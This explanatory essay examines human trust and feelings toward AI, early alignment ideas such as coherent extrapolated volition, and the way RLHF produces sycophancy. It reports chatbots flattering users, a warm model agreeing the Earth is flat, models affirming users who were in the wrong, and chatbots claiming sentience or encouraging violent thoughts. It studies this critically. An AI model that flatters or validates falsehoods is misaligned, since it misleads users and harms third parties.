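On the analogical route, people judge a system by the category it belongs to or by what others say about it. They trust an engineer they have never met because the profession requires training and is regulated. Gossip can also build trust. In one experiment that Lee and See cite, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but a rumour that overstated the alarms' reliability counteracted the delay.

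In the affective route, people respond emotionally when a system meets or violates their expectations. A boiler operator quoted in the review used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler's sounds, and felt uncomfortable when a computer took him away from these "sights and smells". His discomfort was a sign that he had lost information, but he couldn't tell from it whether the computer was doing the job worse.

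Lee and See think feelings influence analysis more than the reverse. They base this partly on Damasio's patients, though the interpretation of those cases is still disputed, and partly on the simpler point that people cannot analyse everything. Trust also affects which information people look for and how they interpret it, so a mistaken feeling can keep them from finding or accepting evidence that would correct it.

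Overtrust, as on the *Royal Majesty*, leads to what Lee and See call misuse, and distrust, as in the paper mills, leads to disuse. Disuse can be especially hard to correct because people who never switch a system on don't see it succeed.

A person's overall level of trust can be about right and still cause both errors. Suppose the tumour program is excellent on adults' scans and poor on children's. A doctor with a general feeling of moderate trust in it may follow it too often with children and not often enough with adults. The doctor's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it doesn't distinguish between the system's functions.

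Trusting people are not simply gullible. In one study that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

Trust in a machine also differs from trust in a person, because a machine of this kind has no intentions of its own and only reflects those of its designers. A user who takes a chatbot's warmth as evidence of goodwill is therefore judging a company by how its chatbot talks, and the company may have chosen that way of talking to keep her subscribed.

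### Usefulness and ease

Researchers who studied office software relied much less on feelings to explain its use. In 1989 Fred Davis proposed the technology acceptance model, in which people's use of a system depends mainly on whether they believe it will improve their work (perceived usefulness) and take little effort to use (perceived ease of use). In the first of Davis's two studies, people's reported use of a program correlated 0.63 with perceived usefulness and 0.45 with perceived ease of use.

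The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology, published in 2003, added the influence of other people and the practical support available to users. Its developers also considered anxiety about computers, but did not treat it as a direct cause of people's intentions because they thought expected effort already captured its effect.

These acceptance models predict whether people will use a system, while Lee and See ask whether people rely on it when they should. A doctor who finds the tumour program useful and easy to use may keep following it when it is wrong about children, and the program would still be a success by the standard of an acceptance model.

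Acceptance models may also explain the use of spreadsheets better than the use of companion chatbots. *Development and validation of the generative AI engagement scale* reports that predictors from the Unified Theory explained task-oriented use and self-interested use differently. If comfort from a chatbot counted as usefulness, nearly any reason for using anything would count too, and the model would explain less.

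### Experiments on feelings and trust in AI

In 2020, Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley reviewed two decades of research on trust in AI. They distinguished cognitive trust, which rests on a judgement that a system is competent and reliable, from emotional trust, which rests on feelings towards it. They found that transparency and reliability mattered for cognitive trust, and that human-like features mattered especially for emotional trust. According to Electronics360's *Study takes closer look at the factors behind human trust in AI*, people liked human-like robots more than mechanical-looking ones, but the resemblance could also make them uneasy. Glikson and Woolley warned that many of the experiments were small and short, so trust might develop differently over years of use.

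In 2021 Omri Gillath and colleagues at the University of Kansas tested whether feelings unrelated to a machine can affect trust in it. They studied attachment style, the way a person feels, thinks and behaves in close relationships, and found that insecure people trusted AI less. They then tried to change how secure people felt, using the visualisation and guided imagery described in UCLA's *Are You Mistrustful Of AI?* Participants who felt more anxious about relationships trusted AI less, and those who felt more secure trusted it more. In a third study, cues of security raised trust but merely pleasant cues did not, so a good mood is unlikely to explain the effect.

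The researchers presented this as a way to increase trust. But the exercises did not change the AI, so they could make a person's trust better calibrated only if that person had trusted the AI too little.

*People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* (Petrova, 2025) describes a study that linked attachment anxiety to more problematic use of conversational AI, particularly among people who had an emotional bond with it and saw it as human-like. Despite the apparent conflict, this can be consistent with Gillath's result, because people can rely on AI they don't trust. An anxious person may doubt a chatbot and still return to it every night for reassurance, as she might with a partner she doesn't trust.

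Warmth has a similarly uneven effect. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China chat with a bot about stress for about six minutes. The bot was either warm, with emojis and expressions of care, or formal and efficient. It then gave a scripted recommendation on a moral dilemma. Warmth alone did not make people see the bot as more capable of moral feeling. They tended to trust the warm bot more when the stakes were low, but in life-or-death cases they saw the formal bot as more morally capable, particularly when it accepted harm to one person to save several.

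The participants were adjusting to the seriousness of the situation, which is more discerning than trusting whoever sounds kind. But a formal tone doesn't prove good judgement either. Zhang and Zhao had written the bot's advice in advance, so participants couldn't tell from its manner how reliable it was. One short chat with young, urban and mostly well-educated people is also weak evidence of how trust develops over months.

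People also respond to what they believe their conversation partner is. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, had 492 people take part in text conversations designed to build closeness. In emotional exchanges, AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when the researchers labelled it as human. This fits the analogical route, on which a category changes how people respond to the same behaviour. It also fits *We and It* (Chugunova and Sele, 2020), a review of more than 110 experiments, which found that people behave more rationally and less emotionally towards machines than towards humans. Nass's polite participants applied some social rules to computers, but people evidently do not treat a computer just like a person.

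### Whether use comes before closeness

Most of these experiments treat feelings as a cause of trust or use. Kim (2026), in *Affective Preconditions for AI Safety*, argues instead that people first use AI for practical purposes and then grow close to it. If so, people who oversee AI systems could lose their critical distance without deciding to trust them. Kim fears that they would then find it hard to keep a system off after shutting it down.

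Kim relies on two samples. Kim writes that in the first, of 301 American adults, functional use "temporally preceded" emotional closeness, "not the reverse". But the study was cross-sectional, meaning that it measured each person only once. It could show that heavy users felt closer to AI, but not which came first, because a correlation between use and closeness is the same in either direction. People may have grown close to AI through use, or used it more because they felt close to it. Loneliness could also have increased both. A statistical model in which use leads to closeness does not rule out the other explanations, because the researcher chooses that direction when setting up the model.

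The second sample is better suited to the question. Kim followed 234 university students in Singapore over time and found that habitual interaction predicted deepening attachment, which is evidence that use can lead to closeness. Showing that closeness does not also lead to use would require checking whether students who were more attached at the start increased their use later. Kim mentions no such test in the summary. Even with one, a third factor, such as the end of a friendship, might explain both changes.

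Some evidence also suggests that feelings can come first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a study that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for 12 months. Its results suggest that loneliness may lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, which may in turn make them lonelier. Loneliness is different from closeness to a chatbot, so the study does not directly refute Kim, but it makes it more plausible that feelings and chatbot use affect each other than that the influence runs only one way.

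Kim's data therefore support the claim that habitual use can deepen attachment, at least among these students. Concerns about people who oversee AI systems need separate evidence. An officer or analyst uses a system under orders and with colleagues watching, and may come to depend on it because the work would stop without it, whether or not they feel close to it.

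## How early alignment research treated human emotion, 2001–2022

Early writers on AI alignment learned mainly one thing from the psychology of risk, that people's feelings are a poor guide to the dangers of AI. But they also wanted future AI systems to act on what people care about, much of which shows in their feelings. They therefore needed a way to distinguish the feelings an AI should respect from those it should discount.

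### Feelings as a source of error

In 2000 the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, which became one of the first organisations to work on the risks of advanced AI. In a chapter on cognitive biases and global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2008) used his own history to illustrate the affect heuristic. When he first compared future technologies, he worried about engineered viruses but felt no anxiety about AI, from which he expected the largest benefits. After he worked through the problems in more detail, he still expected about the same benefits, but the most promising technologies now seemed to carry the most difficult risks.

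He also cited a study in which financial analysts who liked an unfamiliar stock tended to expect high returns and low risk from it. With familiar stocks, they expected higher returns from the riskier ones, in line with economic theory. If people judge technology the same way, feelings distort their judgement most when they know little about it, as was the case with advanced AI in 2008.

Feelings also respond weakly to numbers. Researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. In a study of chlorinated drinking water, people would pay only four times as much to avoid a risk of death that was 600 times as large. Yudkowsky suspected that feelings respond even more weakly to human extinction, because people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer can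 discuss extinction with perfect calm. He admitted that this was only his own observation and that nobody had yet studied the psychology of such risks experimentally.

Yudkowsky mostly thought that people felt too little, whereas experts who criticised the public's dread of nuclear power thought that people felt too much. He also complained, however, that journalists cited the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries. Knowing the list of biases doesn't settle who is right about AI, because it contains errors in both directions. Yudkowsky saw this problem, and warned that people who learn about biases can use them to dismiss any argument they dislike. He asked, "If there are no factual errors, then what matters the psychology?" and told readers to refute an opponent's factual claims first.

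Intelligence Explosion's *Not Built to Think About AI*, a chapter of an online book, cites the same insensitivity to numbers but goes further, urging readers to replace "normal human insanity" with the laws of thought. But the bird study shows only that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of birds, not that people care about the wrong things. The deaths of 200,000 birds are worse than the deaths of 2,000 because each death is bad, and people may need to feel something for one bird to see that its death is bad.

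### Warnings against anthropomorphism

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) observed that stories about AI cast it as an enemy that might revolt, an ally that might betray people, or a comrade whose affection might not last. He traced these stories to humans' evolved social instincts. He argued that people could not assume an AI would resent or love its makers, because it would not have evolved among rivals and friends. He used "Friendly" to describe an AI that behaves in ways people would roughly call friendly, whether or not it has anything like a human instinct for friendship.

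The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar warning in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that even people who seem as different as the political theorist Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have similar minds compared with the full range of minds that could exist. A highly intelligent machine might pursue a goal that no human would. In Bostrom's best-known example, an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up everything within reach, including people. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the core of this warning, predicting an AI that is indifferent to humanity and kills people as a side effect of pursuing its own ends.

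In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao argues that people's special fears about AI come from projecting "super" versions of human traits onto machines. He thinks engineers can handle the remaining risks, such as misread X-rays, in the normal way. His criticism applies only partly to the paperclip example, which assumes a machine that pursues one goal relentlessly but not one that feels hatred or ambition. Only evidence about real systems can show how likely such a machine is.

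Both sides argued about what an AI would want. They said less about people who grow fond of a chatbot even though they know it is a program, as some of ELIZA's users may have done.

### What people would want on reflection

To describe what a friendly AI should do, Yudkowsky (2004) distinguished a person's decision from what he called their volition in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

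In Yudkowsky's next example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but he actually hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If an AI could work out what Fred would want with less hatred, it would find that he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore excludes the killing from Fred's volition, and the AI discounts the hatred because Fred himself wishes to be rid of it.

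Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity, meaning the wishes on which people would converge if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Three things weaken the AI's grounds for acting:

- Spread is unpredictability in what the person would want.
- Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if she had one and complain if she didn't.
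- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now.

Emotion still counts in this scheme, because agreement carries more weight when people support their wishes "with stronger emotions or more settled philosophy". A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity could therefore offset a weak, muddled preference held by 60 per cent. But the AI must do more than produce signs of good feeling. Yudkowsky warned that a system trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

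Coherent extrapolated volition handles Fred's hatred well because Fred already condemns hatred. It is less clear how it should treat someone who considers her anger at injustice one of her better qualities, or who could not lose her grief without becoming a different person. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about a simulated grid. Even if enough education would turn the first into the second, it isn't obvious that the hunter-gatherer wanted what the scientist wants all along.

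Yudkowsky's partial answer was that the AI should heed remote future selves mostly when they object. As a future self becomes more distant, its instructions to act should lose weight much faster than its warnings against acting. He also thought that a human helper should stop extrapolating once a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of meddling. He did not set the same limit for a powerful AI, since granting a disastrous wish could kill the person who made it. Much therefore depends on a calculation that Yudkowsky described only as "something complicated".

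### Reading preferences from choices

Other researchers started from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers specify a reward and the system learns to maximise it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes a person's behaviour and infers which reward would explain it.

People make mistakes, so these methods need a model of imperfect choice. A common one, which psychologists and economists used long before alignment researchers did, makes the chance of choosing an option proportional to exp(βU):

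P(a) = exp(βU(a)) / Σ exp(βU(b))

Here P(a) is the probability that the person chooses option a, and U(a) is the value she places on it. The exponential function, exp, turns any number into a positive one. The sum Σ runs over every available option b, including a, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number β, which is zero or more, measures how closely her choices follow her values. She chooses at random if β is 0, and almost always takes the option she values most if β is very large.

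With only two options, a and b, the formula becomes

ln[P(a) / P(b)] = β[U(a) − U(b)]

The left side is the log-odds that she chooses a, which is positive when she does so more than half the time. Her choices reveal only the product on the right, so a strong preference that she follows erratically looks the same as a weak one that she follows reliably.

The formula has no term for mood, so a modeller must account for a passing feeling through either β or U. The modeller can treat the feeling as noise, in which case the person has one stable U and her feelings lower β by contributing to her departures from it. Alternatively, the modeller can let U vary with her state, so that her choices when lonely reveal what she values when lonely.

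Consider an invented user who opens a chatbot on 8 of 10 lonely evenings and on 3 of 10 other evenings.

| Evenings | Opened the chatbot | Share | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 8 of 10 | 80% | 1.39 |
| Other | 3 of 10 | 30% | −0.85 |
| All together | 11 of 20 | 55% | 0.20 |

If β is 1, the log-odds equal the difference in value between opening the chatbot and leaving it alone. A system that pools the evenings infers that she slightly prefers to open it, even though she wants to quite strongly when she is lonely and would rather do something else at other times.

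Pooling causes a worse error if she becomes lonelier. Suppose that 16 of her next 20 evenings are lonely, while her habits on each kind of evening stay the same. She will open the chatbot on about 14 evenings, or 70 per cent, and the pooled log-odds will rise from 0.20 to 0.85. The system will infer that she likes the chatbot much more, although only her loneliness has increased. A company that measures its success by this number benefits when its users are lonely more often.

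A lonely user may understand her need for company better on the evenings when she feels it than when she is calmer, which is a reason not to have the system serve only her calmer self and treat her loneliness as an error. Her choices also depend on what else is available, so opening the chatbot at one in the morning may show only that she prefers it to silence, not to a friend.

More data of the same kind would give better estimates of the two preferences without showing which should count. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a more general result, that the same behaviour fits both a person who rationally pursues her goals and one who perversely pursues the opposite of what she values. They also showed that preferring the simpler explanation doesn't rule out the wrong one. Researchers must therefore add an assumption about how people go wrong, in this example about whether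 loneliness misleads the user or informs her.

Yudkowsky's approach would look for her own view of these feelings. If on both kinds of evening she is glad she can talk to the chatbot when lonely, the system has good reason to answer her. If on both she wishes she called her sister instead, it has reason to help her do that. If her view changes with her mood, her volition is muddled, and the cautious course is to answer when she opens the chatbot but not coax her back.

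### Asking the user

A system could also ask the user. Chen, Tielman and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment Dialogues*, point out that behavioural data cover only what users already do, which is a serious limitation for a program meant to help someone change. If a person wants to exercise but spends every evening on the sofa, a system that relies on her behaviour will infer that she wants to be on the sofa. Chen and colleagues propose that the user and the program discuss any mismatch. In their example, John says that he dislikes his exercise schedule. The program asks whether he has lost his motivation, and learns that he wants more variety and would like to add swimming.

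Chen and colleagues also cite the worry that a company can use the same personal data to steer users towards its own ends. They think open conversation may reduce this risk, because manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning instead of engaging with it. That may be true of an exercise program, but a companion chatbot persuades through conversation. The timing of the question also matters, since a lonely user may answer differently late at night than in the morning.

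Another alternative is to aim at well-being directly. In *Positive AI*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) favour this goal but explain why it is hard to use. Well-being changes slowly while developers adjust AI systems quickly, and many other things in a person's life affect it. A company could learn overnight that a warmer reply had lengthened the lonely user's chats, but it might need months to learn whether her life had improved, and it still might not know whether the chatbot was the reason.

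### Putting feelings into the model

Aliman and Kester's function Uₓ(s, a, s′) includes the observer's mental state, so it can represent how a lonely evening affects a person's values better than a single U can. They build that state from signals inside the body, signals from the surroundings, and past experience. The same person can then value a chatbot differently on two evenings without either value being noise. But they hold these inputs fixed while a person assigns her values and rely on regular updates, comparable to elections, to catch any change, and a yearly update would miss a mood that lasts only a day.

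They also propose a way to combine many people's values. Each person divides a total weight of 1 among measurable factors, which may include emotional ones, and the function adds up everyone's scores. People need to agree only on which factors are allowed, how to add them up and how to check the result, for instance by tracking satisfaction with AI over time. The procedure is fair in some ways, but adding up conflicting feelings does not show which are fitting. If some people find AI lovers comforting and others find them disgusting, the total depends on the size of each group and how its members distribute their weights.

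Manipulation is a further difficulty. Aliman and Kester suggest showing people films or virtual-reality simulations of future events and measuring how pleasant their feelings are as they watch. Whoever makes the film can influence the results through the choice of music. Aliman and Kester also hope that greater well-being will make people's moral judgements more alike and so easier to model, but an AI that worked towards this would partly be changing people to suit its model.

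Gonier, Adduci and LoCascio (2021) argue in *Cross Fertilizing Empathy from Brain to Machine as a Value Alignment Strategy* that moral decisions require empathy. They imagine an AI that calculates a 60 per cent chance of human extinction if the population keeps growing at its current rate. The AI releases a virus that infects everyone and sterilises half of them. They say most people would find this abhorrent, without needing any theory of autonomy, because they would imagine it happening to themselves and those they love.

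Many people would probably react that way, but empathy isn't needed to reject the plan, since an AI with a firm rule against sterilising people without their consent would also reject it. Empathy also favours the people we are close to. Gonier and colleagues note that someone who would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five might decide differently if the one were their own child. A parent may be entitled to that preference, but few people would want it in a machine that serves strangers.

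Gonier and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from emotional empathy, which is sharing the feeling. They call machines psychopaths by default and consider at least cognitive empathy crucial for them. But a con artist also needs to understand what his victim feels, so cognitive empathy alone might only produce a more perceptive psychopath. Something else has to make the system care about the feelings it detects.

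One of their own examples, Delphi, suggests how far a system can get without such caring. Other researchers trained this language model on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations, and it agreed with people about 92 per cent of the time. It could distinguish killing a bear to save your child from killing one to please your child. But it had trouble with unfamiliar cases, such as running a blender at three in the morning, where considering how the neighbours would feel might have helped.

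### Matching the emotional tone of a group

*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defined affective alignment as how closely a model's emotional and moral tone matches that of people in similar situations. People who share an opinion can still express it in different tones. For example, one supporter of masks may call them a badge of love for the community, while another writes in sorrow about the lives lost without them.

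The researchers had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, with 2,000 responses for each subtopic. They compared these with real tweets by American liberals and conservatives, identified by the news outlets they shared. Software scored every tweet for eleven emotions and for moral sentiments such as care and loyalty. The researchers then calculated how similar each model was to each group as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two distributions differ, so a score of 1 means an identical mix of emotions. In a simplified example, if a group's tweets were 60 per cent angry and 40 per cent hopeful and a model's were the reverse, the score would be about 0.83.

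Nearly all the models matched both liberals and conservatives less closely than the two groups matched each other. On COVID-19, every model was closer to the liberals. On abortion, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Of the 12 models trained to follow instructions, 8 came closer to the target group's emotions on COVID-19 when told to write as a liberal or a conservative, but a gap remained.

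These results depend on software that labels emotions imperfectly and on Twitter users, who may express more anger in public than they feel in private. They still show that a model can take a group's side without sounding like its members. He and colleagues do not claim that a closer match is always better. A closer match could matter for a model that moderates online discussions, because one that shares only liberals' moral tone might flag a conservative's comment that mask-wearing is a personal choice. But a model can't match both groups' tones where they conflict, and a person who writes in despair needs a reader who recognises the despair without answering in the same mood.

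In USC Viterbi's *Not Feeling It* (2024), He says that a fitting emotional tone "fosters trust and a sense of reliability" and helps people accept what a model writes. The study did not measure trust or acceptance. Bickmore and Picard's experiment with a sociable exercise adviser makes the claim plausible, though participants' extra trust in the adviser did not come from better advice.

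## How training on human approval produced flattery, 2022–2026

While some researchers were asking how an AI could infer what people value, developers settled on a simpler approach, showing people two answers and asking which was better. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they had trained a small language model on such choices, and that raters preferred its answers to those of a model more than a hundred times its size. OpenAI also used this method, called RLHF, to train ChatGPT, which it released that November.

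People sometimes approve of an answer because it pleases them, so RLHF can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed human comparisons of the kind developers train on and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habit

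Developers usually begin RLHF with a model already trained to imitate good answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices.

A second program, the reward model, then learns to give each answer a number, called its reward, that would explain the choices. Developers commonly fit it with the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs:

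P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)]

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. This is the choice formula from research on inferring preferences, with two options and β fixed at 1, so the log-odds that a rater prefers A are r_A − r_B. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until the formula gives a high probability to the choices raters made.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that pursued reward alone might drift into odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and maximise

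average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

The symbol π₀ stands for the probabilities that the starting model gives to each answer, and π for those of the trained model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. The β in this expression is a different quantity from the one in the choice formula, since it sets the price of moving away. The best possible π under this rule multiplies the starting odds between any two answers by a factor that depends on their rewards:

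π(A) / π(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp[(r_A − r_B) / β]

In an invented example, a user asks a model for an opinion of her business plan. One answer says the plan is ready for investors. The other says, accurately, that the costs don't add up. The starting model is equally likely to give either answer. Raters prefer the flattering one 60 per cent of the time, so the odds in its favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and its reward is higher by ln 1.5, about 0.405.

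| Penalty β | Odds of flattery after training | Flattering share of the two answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

When β is 1, the trained model flatters exactly as often as raters preferred flattery. When β is 0.1, the exponent is ten times as large, and the odds of flattery become 1.5 to the power 10, or about 58 to 1. The user will then almost never see the accurate answer, even though raters preferred it in four of every ten comparisons.

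The calculation assumes that the reward model learned the gap exactly, that nothing else contributes to the reward, and that training reaches the best possible π, which real training may not do. It also assumes that the starting model was equally likely to give either answer. If that model had favoured the accurate answer by 58 to 1, the same training would have made the two answers equally likely. The formula gives the same result whether each rater leans slightly towards flattery or 60 per cent of raters always want it and 40 per cent never do.

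By the same arithmetic, training would have favoured accuracy if raters had chosen accurate answers over flattering ones 60 per cent of the time. RLHF amplifies whatever raters prefer, so its effect on flattery depends on who the raters are, what the developer asks them to judge and which other rewards the developer adds.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced their negative emotions.

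The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them alone. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably made the shift worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

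The business plan example shows how changing the signals' weights could do this. Suppose raters' taste for flattery gives the flattering answer an advantage of 0.405, and a separate accuracy signal gives the accurate answer an advantage of 0.5. With β at 0.1, the model is then about 2.6 times as likely to give the accurate answer as the flattering one. If the developer halves the weight of the accuracy signal, the flattering answer becomes about 4.7 times as likely as the accurate one. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives none. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and describes no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs signal.

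Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. The safety tests mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research projects on emotional reliance and on models that mirror their users.

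Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put more weight on the approval of users in the trial and released the update, a decision it later described as the wrong call. The trial could hardly have shown whether the testers were right, because it measured whether users liked the answers, and the new training signal had rewarded the model for exactly that. The testers were also relying on a feeling, but they knew how the model was supposed to behave.

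By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and restored the previous version over the next day or so. The company said such behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's own specification of how its models should behave has a section against sycophancy.

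OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when user trials look good. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with users who enjoy a flattering answer and regret it a week later, but it would do less for users whose wishes the chatbot has changed.

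### Training a model to sound warm

Flattery can also appear when nobody rewards it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations, making each reply warmer while keeping its meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five models of different sizes, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

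The researchers gave the original and the warm models questions with known answers. The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets. Their error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, from original error rates that ranged between 4 and 35 per cent. (The paper's abstract speaks of rises of 10 to 30 points, well above this average.)

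The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 when she expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points when she stated a false belief and 12.1 when she also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user says that she feels down about everything lately and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects her, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

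Any further training might damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of their increase in errors, which was still 6.99 points after the researchers adjusted for length. All but the smallest warm model did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests could have released a warm model without noticing the problem, much as OpenAI did.

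It isn't clear why a friendlier style leads to errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften or withhold the truth to be kind, so models that learn from human writing may learn to do the same. Raters may also have rewarded kindness over correctness during the earlier training that all five models had been through. Simply instructing a model to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

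The experiment may exaggerate the danger in everyday use, as the researchers acknowledge, because people may seldom mention that they are sad when they ask a factual question. Companies may also train their products more carefully. On the other hand, the test questions all had clear answers, and a model has much more room to give a kind but untrue answer when a lonely user asks whether her sister was wrong not to call.

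### Flattery and quarrels between people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study personal advice of that sort in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They use the term "social sycophancy" for excessive affirmation of the user herself, including her actions and self-image. A model can flatter her in this way while contradicting what she says, for example by answering "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

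The researchers found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these posters were in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51 per cent of cases on average. The Decoder describes a poster who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply explained that visitors are meant to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up "commendable".

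Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot that either took their side or did not.

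People who talked to the approving chatbot about a real conflict rated themselves about one point (25 per cent) higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels, where participants were 21 to 28 per cent less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75 per cent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read approving ones.

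These experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones. They had no neutral reply because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. The results therefore can't show how much of the difference came from flattery hardening people's positions and how much came from criticism softening them. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The imagined quarrels are stronger evidence of harm because other people had already judged the participant's side to be wrong.

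When a user asks a chatbot about a quarrel, the answer also affects the other person involved. Ifländer and colleagues count this among the harms to third parties, who may miss out on an apology because of a conversation they never saw. The user's rating of the answer can't capture that loss.

Participants still preferred the flattering replies. They rated these replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. Some described the AI as objective or fair when it had only echoed their views. The Bradley–Terry example assumed this kind of preference, and a developer who trained on these ratings would increase the flattery that made people less willing to apologise.

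People trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when the same reply was labelled as human. It influenced their view of the quarrel just as much under either label.

### Delusions that chatbots reinforced

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes much worse outcomes than a missing apology, based on chat logs from 19 people containing 391,562 messages. One user discussed drugs, misdiagnosed mental illness and supposed discoveries in physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions.

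The researchers defined 28 features of messages, such as a claim by the chatbot to be sentient, and had a language model check every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels agreed with the researchers' about as well as the researchers agreed with one another. More than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of their messages, and the chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of theirs. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

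These figures do not measure how often chatbots affect people this way. Participants came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, many came from a support group, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, produced most of the chatbots' messages, so the sample is also weak evidence about other systems.

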